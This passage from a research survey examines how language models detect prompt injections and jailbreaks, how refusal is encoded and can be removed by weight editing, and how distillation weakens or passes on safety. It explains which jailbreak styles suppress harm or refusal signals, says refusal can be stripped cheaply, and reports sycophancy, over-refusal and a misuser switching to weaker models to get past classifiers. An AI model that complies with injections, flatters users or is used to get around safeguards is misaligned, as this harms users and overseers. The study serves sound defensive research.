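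The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dong and colleagues measured whether the model notices an injection, while Ye and colleagues measured to whom the model attributes it. A model could notice a directive in a tool result and still treat it as the user's. In Qwen3-8B, the question that best matched the injection probe was whether a tool output contained a directive about how to respond, which is not quite the same as recognising that the directive has no authority.

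### Where the information starts to affect the action

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used causal tracing to test when such information affects what a model does. The study presented the same command, such as a sum to calculate, either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. In the strictest test, quotation marks accompanied one role in the probe's training data and the other in its test data, so a probe that relied on punctuation would fail. Probes distinguished the two roles with an AUROC of 0.924 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B.

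They then took pairs of prompts, one that needed a weather tool and one that needed a calculator, and patched only the part of the hidden state that lay along the instruction-versus-data direction:

h′ = h + d (d · (h_D − h))

Here h is the original state, h_D is the state from the other prompt, and d is the direction, scaled to length 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, patching only the component along d never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, although the role was already readable there. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice 82% to 98% of the time. Patching everything except this component changed the choice at most 7% of the time.

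The prompts in each pair differed in which tool the user wanted, not in whether the text was an instruction. So the experiment shows that late layers are sensitive to this direction, but not that the model normally uses it to decide whom to obey. In real AgentDojo attacks, editing along the same kind of direction left the attack success rate almost unchanged (33.8% against 34.6%). Editing along a direction calculated from successful and failed attacks lowered it to 21.2%, so the direction a probe can read most clearly is evidently not always the one that controls the behaviour.

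A separate scan covered five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model.

| Model | Correct without an attack | ASR | First layer with a perfect probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 75% | 32.1% | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% | 8 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 37.1% | 4 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 47.0% | 4 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, quantised | 100% | 42.5% | 8 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 27.1% | 4 of 32 |

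Every model encoded the distinction early, yet larger Qwen models were if anything easier to attack. The difference between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models is small, and the researchers had quantised the largest model, storing its weights less precisely to fit it on one graphics card. The 20-point gap between Qwen2.5-7B and the similarly sized Llama is more striking. Yu and colleagues conclude that parameter count alone does not explain vulnerability, and suggest training and conversation format as possible causes.

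They also warn that the scan used a weaker probe test than their main experiment. The probes were tested on new wording around the command, but not on the reversal of quotation marks. In a similar test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a probe was 88% accurate at the first layer, where the model has hardly processed the text. The last column may therefore partly reflect surface cues.

### Recognising harm and refusing

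Jailbreaks raise the same question about harmful requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations. Strengthening the harmfulness direction could make the model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing whether it judged the instruction harmful.

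According to *HARC* (2026), whether a jailbreak suppresses the model's harm signal, its refusal signal or both depends on the attack. A prompt that gave the model an unrestricted persona weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. An attack that disguised the request as code weakened both, so the model represented the request much like a harmless prompt. Prompts refined by another model suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. With the persona and the refined prompts, both signals returned strongly after the model had begun its harmful answer, too late to change the answer's course.

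Failing to recognise harm is therefore only part of the explanation. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) had already found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal in most models, but the types of jailbreak that lowered it most were not the most successful.

### One direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that one direction in each model's internal activations largely controlled refusal. Suppressing this direction made the models answer harmful requests they normally refused, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones, such as listing the health benefits of yoga.

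People with access to a model's weights can permanently remove its tendency to refuse requests, for less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. Most abilities survive. Llama-3-70B's score on the knowledge test MMLU went from 79.9 to 79.8, and its score on school mathematics went from 91.2 to 90.8. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, consistently fell, perhaps because some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

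Later studies found a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and found distinct directions for them. Strengthening any of these directions raised refusals in much the same way. But when they suppressed the safety direction, models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

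In the original study, Llama-2 models were a partial exception. With their usual system prompt, which includes safety guidelines, they kept much of their resistance after losing the refusal direction. They complied with 22.6% of harmful requests at 7 billion parameters and 4.4% at 70 billion, compared with 79.9% and 62.9% without the prompt. Perhaps the larger model was better at following the guidelines, though Arditi and colleagues doubt that the prompt's content alone explains the difference.

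Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, tried a narrower intervention, switching off 50 of the 350,208 neurons they studied in Qwen3-4B and sending it 520 harmful requests. The form of the answer changed in 80% of cases, mostly from a stock refusal to a warning that the act was illegal or dangerous, but only three answers gave harmful help. In a smaller test, however, they counted 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance. The result seems to depend on whether engaging with a request while warning about it counts as complying.

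### Safety training and the first few words

Safety training can be shallow in another sense. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their pretrained versions at each position in a harmful answer. Their measure was the KL divergence,

D = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the chat model and the pretrained model give to each possible next token. It is zero where the two models agree. In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much larger in the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had mostly changed how an answer begins.

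Starting a model's answer with a refusal is often enough to prevent a harmful one. The pretrained Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers began its answer with an apology and a refusal. When an answer already began with harmful text, the chat models continued it more than half the time. Qi and colleagues explain that a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening during training, so it gets little training in recovering from one. A few steps of further training were enough to raise the chat Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

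But how shallow the protection is depends on how developers train the model. Qi and colleagues made it deeper by training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages, which suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly overall as standard preference training did, and 2.7 times as strongly even at tokens 20 to 100.

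A model may still recognize that an answer is harmful well after it has started writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal harm signal grows stronger as a harmful answer continues. The signal is clearest at the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, which the researchers inserted partway through the answer.

### Size and training in Qwen's sycophancy circuits

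Liu and colleagues also studied sycophancy in five Qwen models. Their resistance score is based on how strongly a model favours "No" over "Yes" as its first word when a user's claim is false. The layout ratio compares the last layer's contribution to that choice with the signal already present before that layer.

| Model | Post-training generation | Resistance score | Layout ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
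| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.5 | 2.59 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.5 | 6.42 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 13.09 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5 | 13.72 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5 | 19.34 | 0.23 |

The researchers conclude that resistance rises roughly with the logarithm of size, so each doubling adds about the same amount, while the layout follows the generation of post-training. But the five models differ in both size and generation, and the largest are also the oldest. Within a generation, doubling the size adds 3.8 points in Qwen3.5 and 5.6 in Qwen2.5, which supports some effect of size. The two 4-billion-parameter models differ by 6.7 points, so changing generation matters at least as much as doubling the size. Raw scores of this kind also may not be comparable between models.

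The claim about layout is weaker. The two Qwen3.5 models have similar ratios, but the two Qwen2.5 models have the highest and lowest in the table.

An experiment on the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, is more informative. The model corrected 52% of false claims in a set of 200, and 88% after the researchers doubled the influence of ten neurons. They added no training, so the model must already have had the knowledge to make most of those corrections. The same circuit also made it give up correct answers when a user objected, which it did on 11 of 30 questions. Switching off 20 neurons stopped this but also made the model worse at correcting false claims.

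### What cheap removal can establish

Removing a large model's tendency to refuse plainly harmful requests mostly doesn't damage its other abilities, even at 72 billion parameters. Refusal is therefore separable from the abilities that standard tests measure. This favours the disposition account, because if resistance were simply part of general ability, removing it should damage the rest.

Recognising subtle manipulation could still require ability. Suppressing refusal may leave a demanding recognition process intact and only stop it from affecting the answer. Tests of general knowledge and mathematics would not detect damage to that process. The requests in these experiments were also openly harmful, so they were easy to recognise.

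Being easy to remove also doesn't make a behavior easy to train. Wei and colleagues' sycophancy training worked on larger models but failed on one with 8 billion parameters, apparently because that model could not tell which claims were true. No one has found an equally general direction for controlling how models respond to injections. The directions that Yu and colleagues used against attacks through one source, such as a tool's output, did little against attacks through stored memory, and a fixed direction failed against attackers who adapted.

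The evidence that models notice an attack and comply anyway is strongest for standard injections, which probes can detect even in a model with 2 billion parameters. When an attack imitates a trusted source or disguises a harmful purpose, models often seem to miss something important. Whether larger models would notice it is largely untested, because Ye and colleagues probed only four models, and only two of those came from the same family.

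## What smaller models inherit through distillation

Developers often build small models by training them to imitate larger ones, so a small model's resistance to manipulation depends partly on how much of the larger model's resistance this training preserves. If resistance is mainly a disposition, a small student should be able to learn it from a robust teacher. But developers usually distil models to pass on reasoning or general helpfulness, and the students often get better at those and worse at refusing harmful requests. This loss seems to come more from the training data than from the students' size.

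### Three ways to copy a teacher

The classic form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised in 2015, trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A network gives each token i a raw score z_i, then turns the scores into probabilities using a temperature T:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / (sum of e^(z_j/T) over all tokens j)

Raising T makes the probabilities more even. If p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, both at temperature T, the loss is

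loss = (1 − α) · (loss on a reference answer) + α · T² · KL(p ‖ q)

KL is the divergence described in the previous section, which is zero when the two models agree. The constant α sets the balance between the two goals, and T² makes up for the weaker training signal at higher temperatures.

Suppose a user makes a harmful request, and there are only three possible first tokens for the answer. The teacher's scores for them are 4, 2 and 0, and the student's are 2, 2 and 0.

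| | "Sorry" | "However" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, T = 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Teacher, T = 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Student, T = 2 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% |

At T = 2 the divergence is about 0.12, and multiplying by T² gives 0.48. Training lowers the divergence by making "Sorry" more likely and the other two tokens less likely. The student also learns how likely the teacher was to start with the other tokens, which a single written refusal would not show.

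A second method fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers. It needs only text, so it works even when a company sells access to a model but hides its probabilities.

The third method, on-policy distillation, has the student write the answers and the teacher score them token by token. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, use the loss

loss = average over prompts and student answers of Σ KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

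where q_t and p_t are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token t, given what the student has written so far. If the student starts to comply with a harmful request, the teacher can show it how to recover from that point. The teacher's own answers might never contain that mistake, so a student that only copied them would get no practice in correcting it.

### What the training prompts leave out

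All three losses are averages over a set of training prompts, so the teacher's behaviour under attack affects them only if the prompts include attacks. Two teachers could write exactly the same answers to 10,000 questions about cooking and coding even if one resists every planted instruction and the other obeys them all. Students fine-tuned on those answers would receive identical data, so they could not inherit the difference. To pass on resistance reliably, a developer has to attack the teacher and record its responses.

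Real teachers never give exactly the same answers, and some robustness can get through in the small differences. In 2020, Goldblum and colleagues studied this in image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with tiny changes to the pixels. Their students could inherit a good deal of a teacher's robustness even from unaltered images. They got better results by including attacks. Their method, adversarially robust distillation, alters each image to fool the student and trains the student to give the teacher's answer for the original image:

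min over θ of { average over x of KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x + a)) }

Here a is the attack and θ is the student's parameters. These students resisted attacks better than networks of the same design given ordinary adversarial training. Consistency training applies the same idea to language, with the model as its own teacher, and it reduced sycophancy in Gemini.

Traits can also pass through data that seems unrelated to them, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the filtered numbers acquired the same trait. The transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that when the two start from the same parameters, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs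 moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the prompts are about.

Weakened safety can spread in this way. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) made a teacher less safe by changing its internal activity, and found that students could become less safe too, through harmless training data. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested agents trained on filtered data and found that unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In another, where the agent's tool calls were executed, it was 20.0 points higher than in a control trained on data in the same format. The effect varied widely between training runs, and students did not inherit misbehaviour that the teacher showed only in response to a trigger.

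The mathematics applies equally to good traits, so a robust teacher might pass on some resistance to manipulation through harmless tasks if it shares a base model with its student. But most of the language-model evidence on safety concerns bad traits, and a developer who copies a rival's model usually starts from a different base model.

### Six students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek distilled R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, into six well-known smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) reports that DeepSeek fine-tuned these models on about 800,000 samples from R1. DeepSeek had trained R1 using reinforcement learning with a safety reward on 106,000 prompts, but it documents no such training for the smaller models.

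In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared each distilled model with the model they took to be its starting point. They asked risky questions in Chinese and counted refusals, responsible responses (which also offer constructive guidance) and harmful answers. Each table cell gives the rate before and after distillation.

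| Student | Refusals | Responsible responses | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0% / 59.0% | 49.2% / 47.1% | 15.8% / 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.2% / 60.5% | 62.2% / 49.0% | 7.1% / 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 60.7% / 59.4% | 44.7% / 50.8% | 3.7% / 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9% / 59.4% | 63.7% / 50.5% | 0.0% / 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7% / 62.9% | 63.3% / 52.7% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 52.5% / 55.1% | 50.3% / 53.8% | 6.9% / 3.5% |

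The average refusal rate hardly changed, going from 60.7% to 59.4%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 463 questions, so a shift of a few points in one model could be chance. Three of the Qwen models lost 11 to 13 points in responsible responses, which is too large a drop to be chance. Harmful answers became less common in the four models that had given them most often, but appeared in the two that had given none.

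A multiple-choice test also measured how well the students recognised risky content. The 14-billion-parameter model's score fell the most, from 91.6% to 81.9%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose by about three points. If small size were the main problem, the smallest student's score should have fallen the most. The models that lost more seem to have done so because they started with stronger safeguards.

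This may not be a true "before and after" comparison. Zhang, Lei and colleagues used chat versions as the starting points, but Yamaguchi and colleagues name plain pretrained models for at least two of the six students, the Llama 8B and the Qwen 7B. If Yamaguchi and colleagues are right, those two students had no chat safety training to lose, and their refusals must have come largely from R1's answers. The comparison would then be between two kinds of post-training, and training on R1's answers did nearly as well on refusals as the original developers' safety training.

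The missing safeguards were easy to add. Zhang, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned all six students on about 50,000 examples of safe answers and reasoning. On average, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%, the rate of responsible responses rose to 65.9%, and the rate of harmful answers fell to 1.6%. All three were better than before distillation. Fine-tuning did not change the students' size, so their earlier weakness must have come largely from their training.

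### Distillation and other routes to reasoning

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of turning a chat model into a reasoning model: fine-tuning on written reasoning, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model. They used open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and averaged the results for each method.

| Measure (lower is better) | Chat model | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
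|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Private data leaked after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 82.7% | not given | 5.1% |

Distillation kept toxicity close to its original level and did best on privacy. In the privacy test, the prompt contained people's personal details, which the model had to avoid revealing. Even when the prompt included examples that encouraged disclosure, the distilled models had a leak rate of 49.7%, compared with 96.5% for the chat models.

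Models distilled this way handled harmful requests badly. On a set of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate was about 20% for the chat models and 80% for their distilled versions. The distilled models also refused many more harmless ethics questions than the chat models did. They had become more cautious about some requests and less cautious about others, so the change is hard to describe as a simple gain or loss of resistance.

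DeepSeek also made its distilled models by fine-tuning on written reasoning, so the gap between the "fine-tuned" and "distilled" columns may come from the amount and content of the data rather than the training method. The baselines are not perfectly matched either. Kini and colleagues compare DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student with an ordinary Qwen chat model, although the student started from a version specialised in mathematics.

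Kini and colleagues suggest that the damage grows with how far training shifts a model's answers, measured by KL divergence. This fits the ethics test, where the fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model had moved furthest by a wide margin. It fits the toxicity test less well, because distilled models were much less toxic on average even though the distilled model had moved slightly further than the one trained with reinforcement learning (357 against 346).

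### Harmless data can weaken refusals

R1's students learned from a mixture of data, so the cause of their losses is hard to isolate. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) trained students on only harmless instructions. These students were chat models with 2 to 3 billion parameters that had already learned to refuse, and each teacher was a larger model from the same developer. The students learned from both reference answers and the teacher's probabilities, weighted equally, with no temperature adjustment.

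Half of the experiments used the chat format, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and the other half used plain text. The researchers also fine-tuned students on the same data without a teacher. The table shows the test on which each student's ASR rose most after distillation in the chat format.

| Student and test | Before | No teacher, chat format | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain format |
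|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

For Gemma and Qwen, fine-tuning without a teacher did about as much damage as distillation, so the harmless data was enough to cause it. For Llama, the teacher seems to have added to the damage. The effect also depended on the test. On AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, no distilled student had an attack success rate above 6%.

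The results suggest that the combination of the teacher's and student's formats matters more than the student's format alone, although the researchers conclude that the student's format is the main cause. Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench stayed between 16.9% and 18.3% when only the student or only the teacher used the chat format, and reached 51.4% only when both did. Distillation in the chat format also turned the students' refusal direction away from its original position, while distillation in plain text left it nearly unchanged.

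Training in plain text may partly shift the damage to prompts without the chat format. When tested on SORRY-Bench without that format, the Qwen student trained in plain text had an ASR of 57.7%, up from 44.9% before distillation and slightly above the 54.1% for the student trained in the chat format. A developer who tests only through the normal chat interface could miss this.

### When safe answers teach the wrong lesson

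An obvious remedy is to distil the teacher's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026). They fine-tuned three students on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages, then tested them on 3,150 other prompts. On those test prompts, o1-mini had an attack success rate of only 3.1%.

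| Student | Before | All of o1-mini's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The rise for Llama was not significant across repeated training runs, but the other two rises were. The likely cause is what the researchers call boundary answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without refusing. Another model classified about a third of o1-mini's answers as boundary answers. A capable teacher model can limit its answer to what is safe, but a student that sees only the finished answer may learn to engage with such requests.

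Training only on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were before distillation, and roughly halved Gemma's attack success rate compared with training on all the data. Scores on school mathematics still fell, from 70.4% to 61.5% for Llama. A student trained this way may also start to refuse harmless requests, which neither the safety test nor the mathematics test would detect.

Copying a teacher's reasoning can cause a similar problem. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) put 200 harmful questions into 20 known jailbreak templates and collected R1's reasoning and answers. They used a safety filter to select 1,000 safe examples, added 100 harmless ones, and fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on this data. Against the smallest model, the success rate of an attacker that repeatedly revises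 its prompt fell only from 66% to 54%.

The main cause was a pattern the researchers call weak vacillation, in which the reasoning rejects the harmful request but wavers over harmless-looking parts of the prompt, such as the jailbreak's instruction to play a character. These examples contain nothing harmful, so the filter kept them. Filtering doubled the pattern's share of the data, from 33% to 66%, because it removed so many other examples.

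To check the cause, Zhang, Loye and colleagues removed examples with any other risky pattern, such as reasoning that includes harmful details. The attack success rate (ASR) did not fall. When they also removed the examples with wavering, it fell from 45% to 21%. They then rewrote R1's instructions, telling it to refuse harmful requests at once and not to consider other ways of fulfilling them. Across the four students, the adaptive attacker's average ASR was 63% with the original data and 13% with the new data. The students refused somewhat more harmless requests, but their mathematics and programming scores mostly changed little.

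### Students that write their own safety data

A student can also avoid copying another model's habits by writing its own training data. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, suggest that a model that complies with harmful requests often still knows how to recognise them. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the student harmful prompts, with an added note that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse.
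2. Give it harmless prompts without the note.
3. Discard any answer that a separate safety classifier rejects.
4. Remove the note and fine-tune the student on the remaining reasoning and answers.

Lee and colleagues justify this with a formula for how far training moves the student. Let a be the chance that the student's own answer to a prompt passes the filter, and r any set of target probabilities over answers that pass. Then

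KL(r ‖ student) = −ln a + KL(r ‖ student's own passing answers)

If one answer in five passes, the first term is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 whatever data is used. The second term is zero only when the targets follow the student's own passing answers, so a teacher with a different style adds to the change. The added note also shifts the student's answers somewhat, so ThinkSafe has an advantage over a teacher only if that shift is small enough. A smaller change does not guarantee a safer model, so the experiments matter more than the formula.

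Lee and colleagues compared safety training methods on seven models from the Qwen3 and R1-distilled families. They averaged the rates of harmful answers on three tests with the rate of needless refusals, and ThinkSafe had the lowest average for six of the seven models. Distillation from R1 sometimes increased harmful answers. Training Qwen3-4B on SafeChain, a set of R1's reasoning and answers, raised its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, from 8.3% to 41.2%. Training it with ThinkSafe instead lowered the rate from 8.3% to 0.3% and raised the model's average score on reasoning tests from 74.5% to 77.2%.

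The exception was the 8-billion-parameter Llama student of R1. STAR-1, the small policy-based dataset described earlier, made it safer than ThinkSafe did but somewhat weakened its reasoning. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' acknowledgment that their method needs a student that already has some safety knowledge to bring out. If Yamaguchi and colleagues are right that this student started from a plain pretrained model, it may have had less of that knowledge.

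The note in the first step was essential. Without it, Qwen3-8B averaged 21.3%, slightly worse than its original 19.6%. With ThinkSafe, it averaged 4.5%. Filtering alone kept mainly prompts the model already handled safely, so the model had little to learn from them.

On-policy distillation also trains the student on its own answers, but a teacher corrects them. Lee and colleagues used the smallest Qwen3 model as its own teacher and showed the note only to the teacher. The resulting model was about as safe as ThinkSafe's (averages of 28.9% and 29.7%, respectively), but training took 37 hours instead of three.

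Shang and colleagues used an outside teacher called SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its developers had rewritten risky web pages in its pretraining data as safe text, refusals and educational articles. The prompts for distillation came from the same material, so they elicited the teacher's safe behaviour. When a student of the same size was later trained on mathematics, its average attack success rate (ASR) rose by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 11.6 for a model with only ordinary safety training. The student also scored 48.2% on tests of general ability, compared with the teacher's 27.4%. The same teacher improved Llama students with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so a student can learn some safe behaviour from a model smaller and less capable than itself.

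A student model doesn't have to inherit its teacher's faults. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher so strongly that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The teacher's students, trained with a localised form of on-policy distillation, did not inherit this over-refusal.

### A refusal that depends on the first sentence

A distilled model can copy the look of careful reasoning without using it in the same way. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 and in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. For each model, they chose 32 prompts that it sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, depending on its chain of thought. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model finish it ten times from each cut, and measured how much the outcomes still varied.

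In the distilled model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused or complied. For one request about a crime, an opening that described someone else asking the question led to a refusal in all 15 continuations. A nearly identical opening, in which the model itself was trying to work out how to commit the crime, almost always led to compliance. The same openings had broadly similar effects on R1's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually during the reasoning.

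Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may have taught the student the form of deliberation without its full function. R1 learned to reason by trying different approaches and being rewarded for good results, while its students only imitated its text. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the comparison with GPT-OSS-20B can't confirm it, because that model is larger, has a different design, and went through deliberative alignment. They also did not test R1. If R1's refusals also depend on its opening sentence, the student may have copied R1 faithfully.

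Other results suggest that the copied reasoning does have some effect. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals in ThinkSafe's training data, R1's 7-billion-parameter student had a safety average of 44.4% instead of 29.5% (lower is safer). But the reasoning may not need to be long. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that short reasoning written by GPT-4o made their students about as safe as R1's longer reasoning did, even after they had improved R1's.

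A better test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same safety prompts, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. The hypothesis would be much better supported if only the imitation-trained copy's refusals depended on the first sentence of its response.

### Is small size or poor data to blame?

A student may resist manipulation poorly because it is too small to learn what it could from the data, or because it learns the wrong thing from the data. Separating these explanations requires varying the student's size while holding the data fixed, and varying the data while holding the size fixed. Zhang, Loye and colleagues did both by training R1's Qwen students of two sizes on the same sets of examples. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over 50 harmful questions, asked directly and through two kinds of jailbreak.

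| Student | No extra training | R1's original reasoning | Improved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 63.3% | 38.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 52.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% |

When both students were trained on the original reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model's attack success rate (ASR) was 6.7 percentage points lower than the 7-billion-parameter model's, a gap small enough to be chance. Improving the data lowered the smaller model's ASR by 31.3 points, nearly five times as much. The smaller model with good data was also far safer than the larger one with poor data.

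Larger student models can also become less safe when trained on the same data. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues used o1-mini's answers to train models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, the attack success rate rose by 8.4 points for Llama 2, 6.8 for Gemma 3 and 0.9 for Qwen3. It had risen by 2.6 points for the smaller Qwen3 model, so size may help within that family. The larger Llama and Gemma models came from different generations than the smaller ones, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

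A larger or safer teacher doesn't guarantee a safer student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* trained six students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the policy-based reasoning of several teachers. The larger teachers answered more safely, but their students were not consistently safer. The students' unsafe answers also stayed closer to what they would have written before distillation, which suggests that the training had not removed the old behaviour. On many of the prompts where a student's first answer was unsafe, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe. The students could evidently detect the problem in these prompts but did not reliably respond safely.

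A teacher's data can be a poor match even for a student of about the same size. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student write safety data for each other. R1's student became safer, but Qwen3's average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points.

Their main experiment gives some evidence of how size might help. The table shows harmful answers on HarmBench for Qwen3 models of four sizes. STAR-1 trains every model on the same 1,000 examples, while ThinkSafe trains each model on data that model wrote itself.

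| Qwen3 model | Before | After STAR-1 | After ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.4% | 56.6% | 40.4% |
| 1.7B | 52.7% | 37.4% | 28.7% |
| 4B | 38.2% | 33.7% | 9.6% |
| 8B | 35.1% | 24.4% | 9.1% |

Larger models gave fewer harmful answers before any of this training. STAR-1 then reduced the rate by between 12% and 30% of its starting value, with no steady trend by size. ThinkSafe reduced it by 41% and 45% in the two smaller models and by about 75% in the two larger ones. The larger models may have gained more because they wrote better examples of how to refuse. That would support the interaction hypothesis, but it would also mean that a small model could gain some of the same benefit from examples that suit it.

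## What this means for safety plans that rely on distillation

Several safety plans depend on what distillation carries over from one model to another. Companies want cheap models that are as safe as their flagships, and they use small classifiers to guard the flagships. US officials worry that foreign rivals will copy frontier models without their safeguards. Some researchers hope to use distillation to leave dangerous knowledge behind. These plans rest on different assumptions about resistance, some much better supported than others.

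### A small model trained on a robust large one

Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explains in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that major AI companies routinely distil their best models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series. A developer who expects safety to carry over with the other abilities assumes that the student model will resist whatever its teacher resists, including kinds of attack missing from the training data.

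The best evidence on whether distillation makes students more resistant is mixed. Good data made R1's 7-billion-parameter student far more resistant, but safe answers from o1-mini made two of three students easier to jailbreak. Developers therefore have to test the student even when the teacher is robust. The choice of attacks matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

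Suppose a teacher has an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% per attempt on every kind of attack. Its student also has an ASR of 1% on attacks like those in its training, but 10% on held-out ones. If h is the share of attacks that are held-out, the student's overall ASR is

(1 − h) · 1% + h · 10%

| Held-out share of attacks (h) | Student's overall ASR | Successes per 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 100 |
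| 5% | 1.45% | 145 |
| 20% | 2.8% | 280 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 550 |

In a test on familiar attacks alone, 1% of attacks would succeed against either model, which implies 100 successes per 10,000 attacks. That estimate is right for the teacher. But if a fifth of the attacks are held-out, the student falls for 80 familiar attacks and 200 held-out ones, 2.8 times the estimate. The gap is wider for a single persistent attacker. Ten independent attempts succeed at least once about 10% of the time with familiar attacks and about 65% of the time with held-out ones.

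The mix of attacks also changes, because attackers can switch to whatever attack or model works. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a researcher who spent several weeks using Claude for risky work on bird flu. Anthropic's biology classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mainly clerical help, since neither could do expert-level biology.

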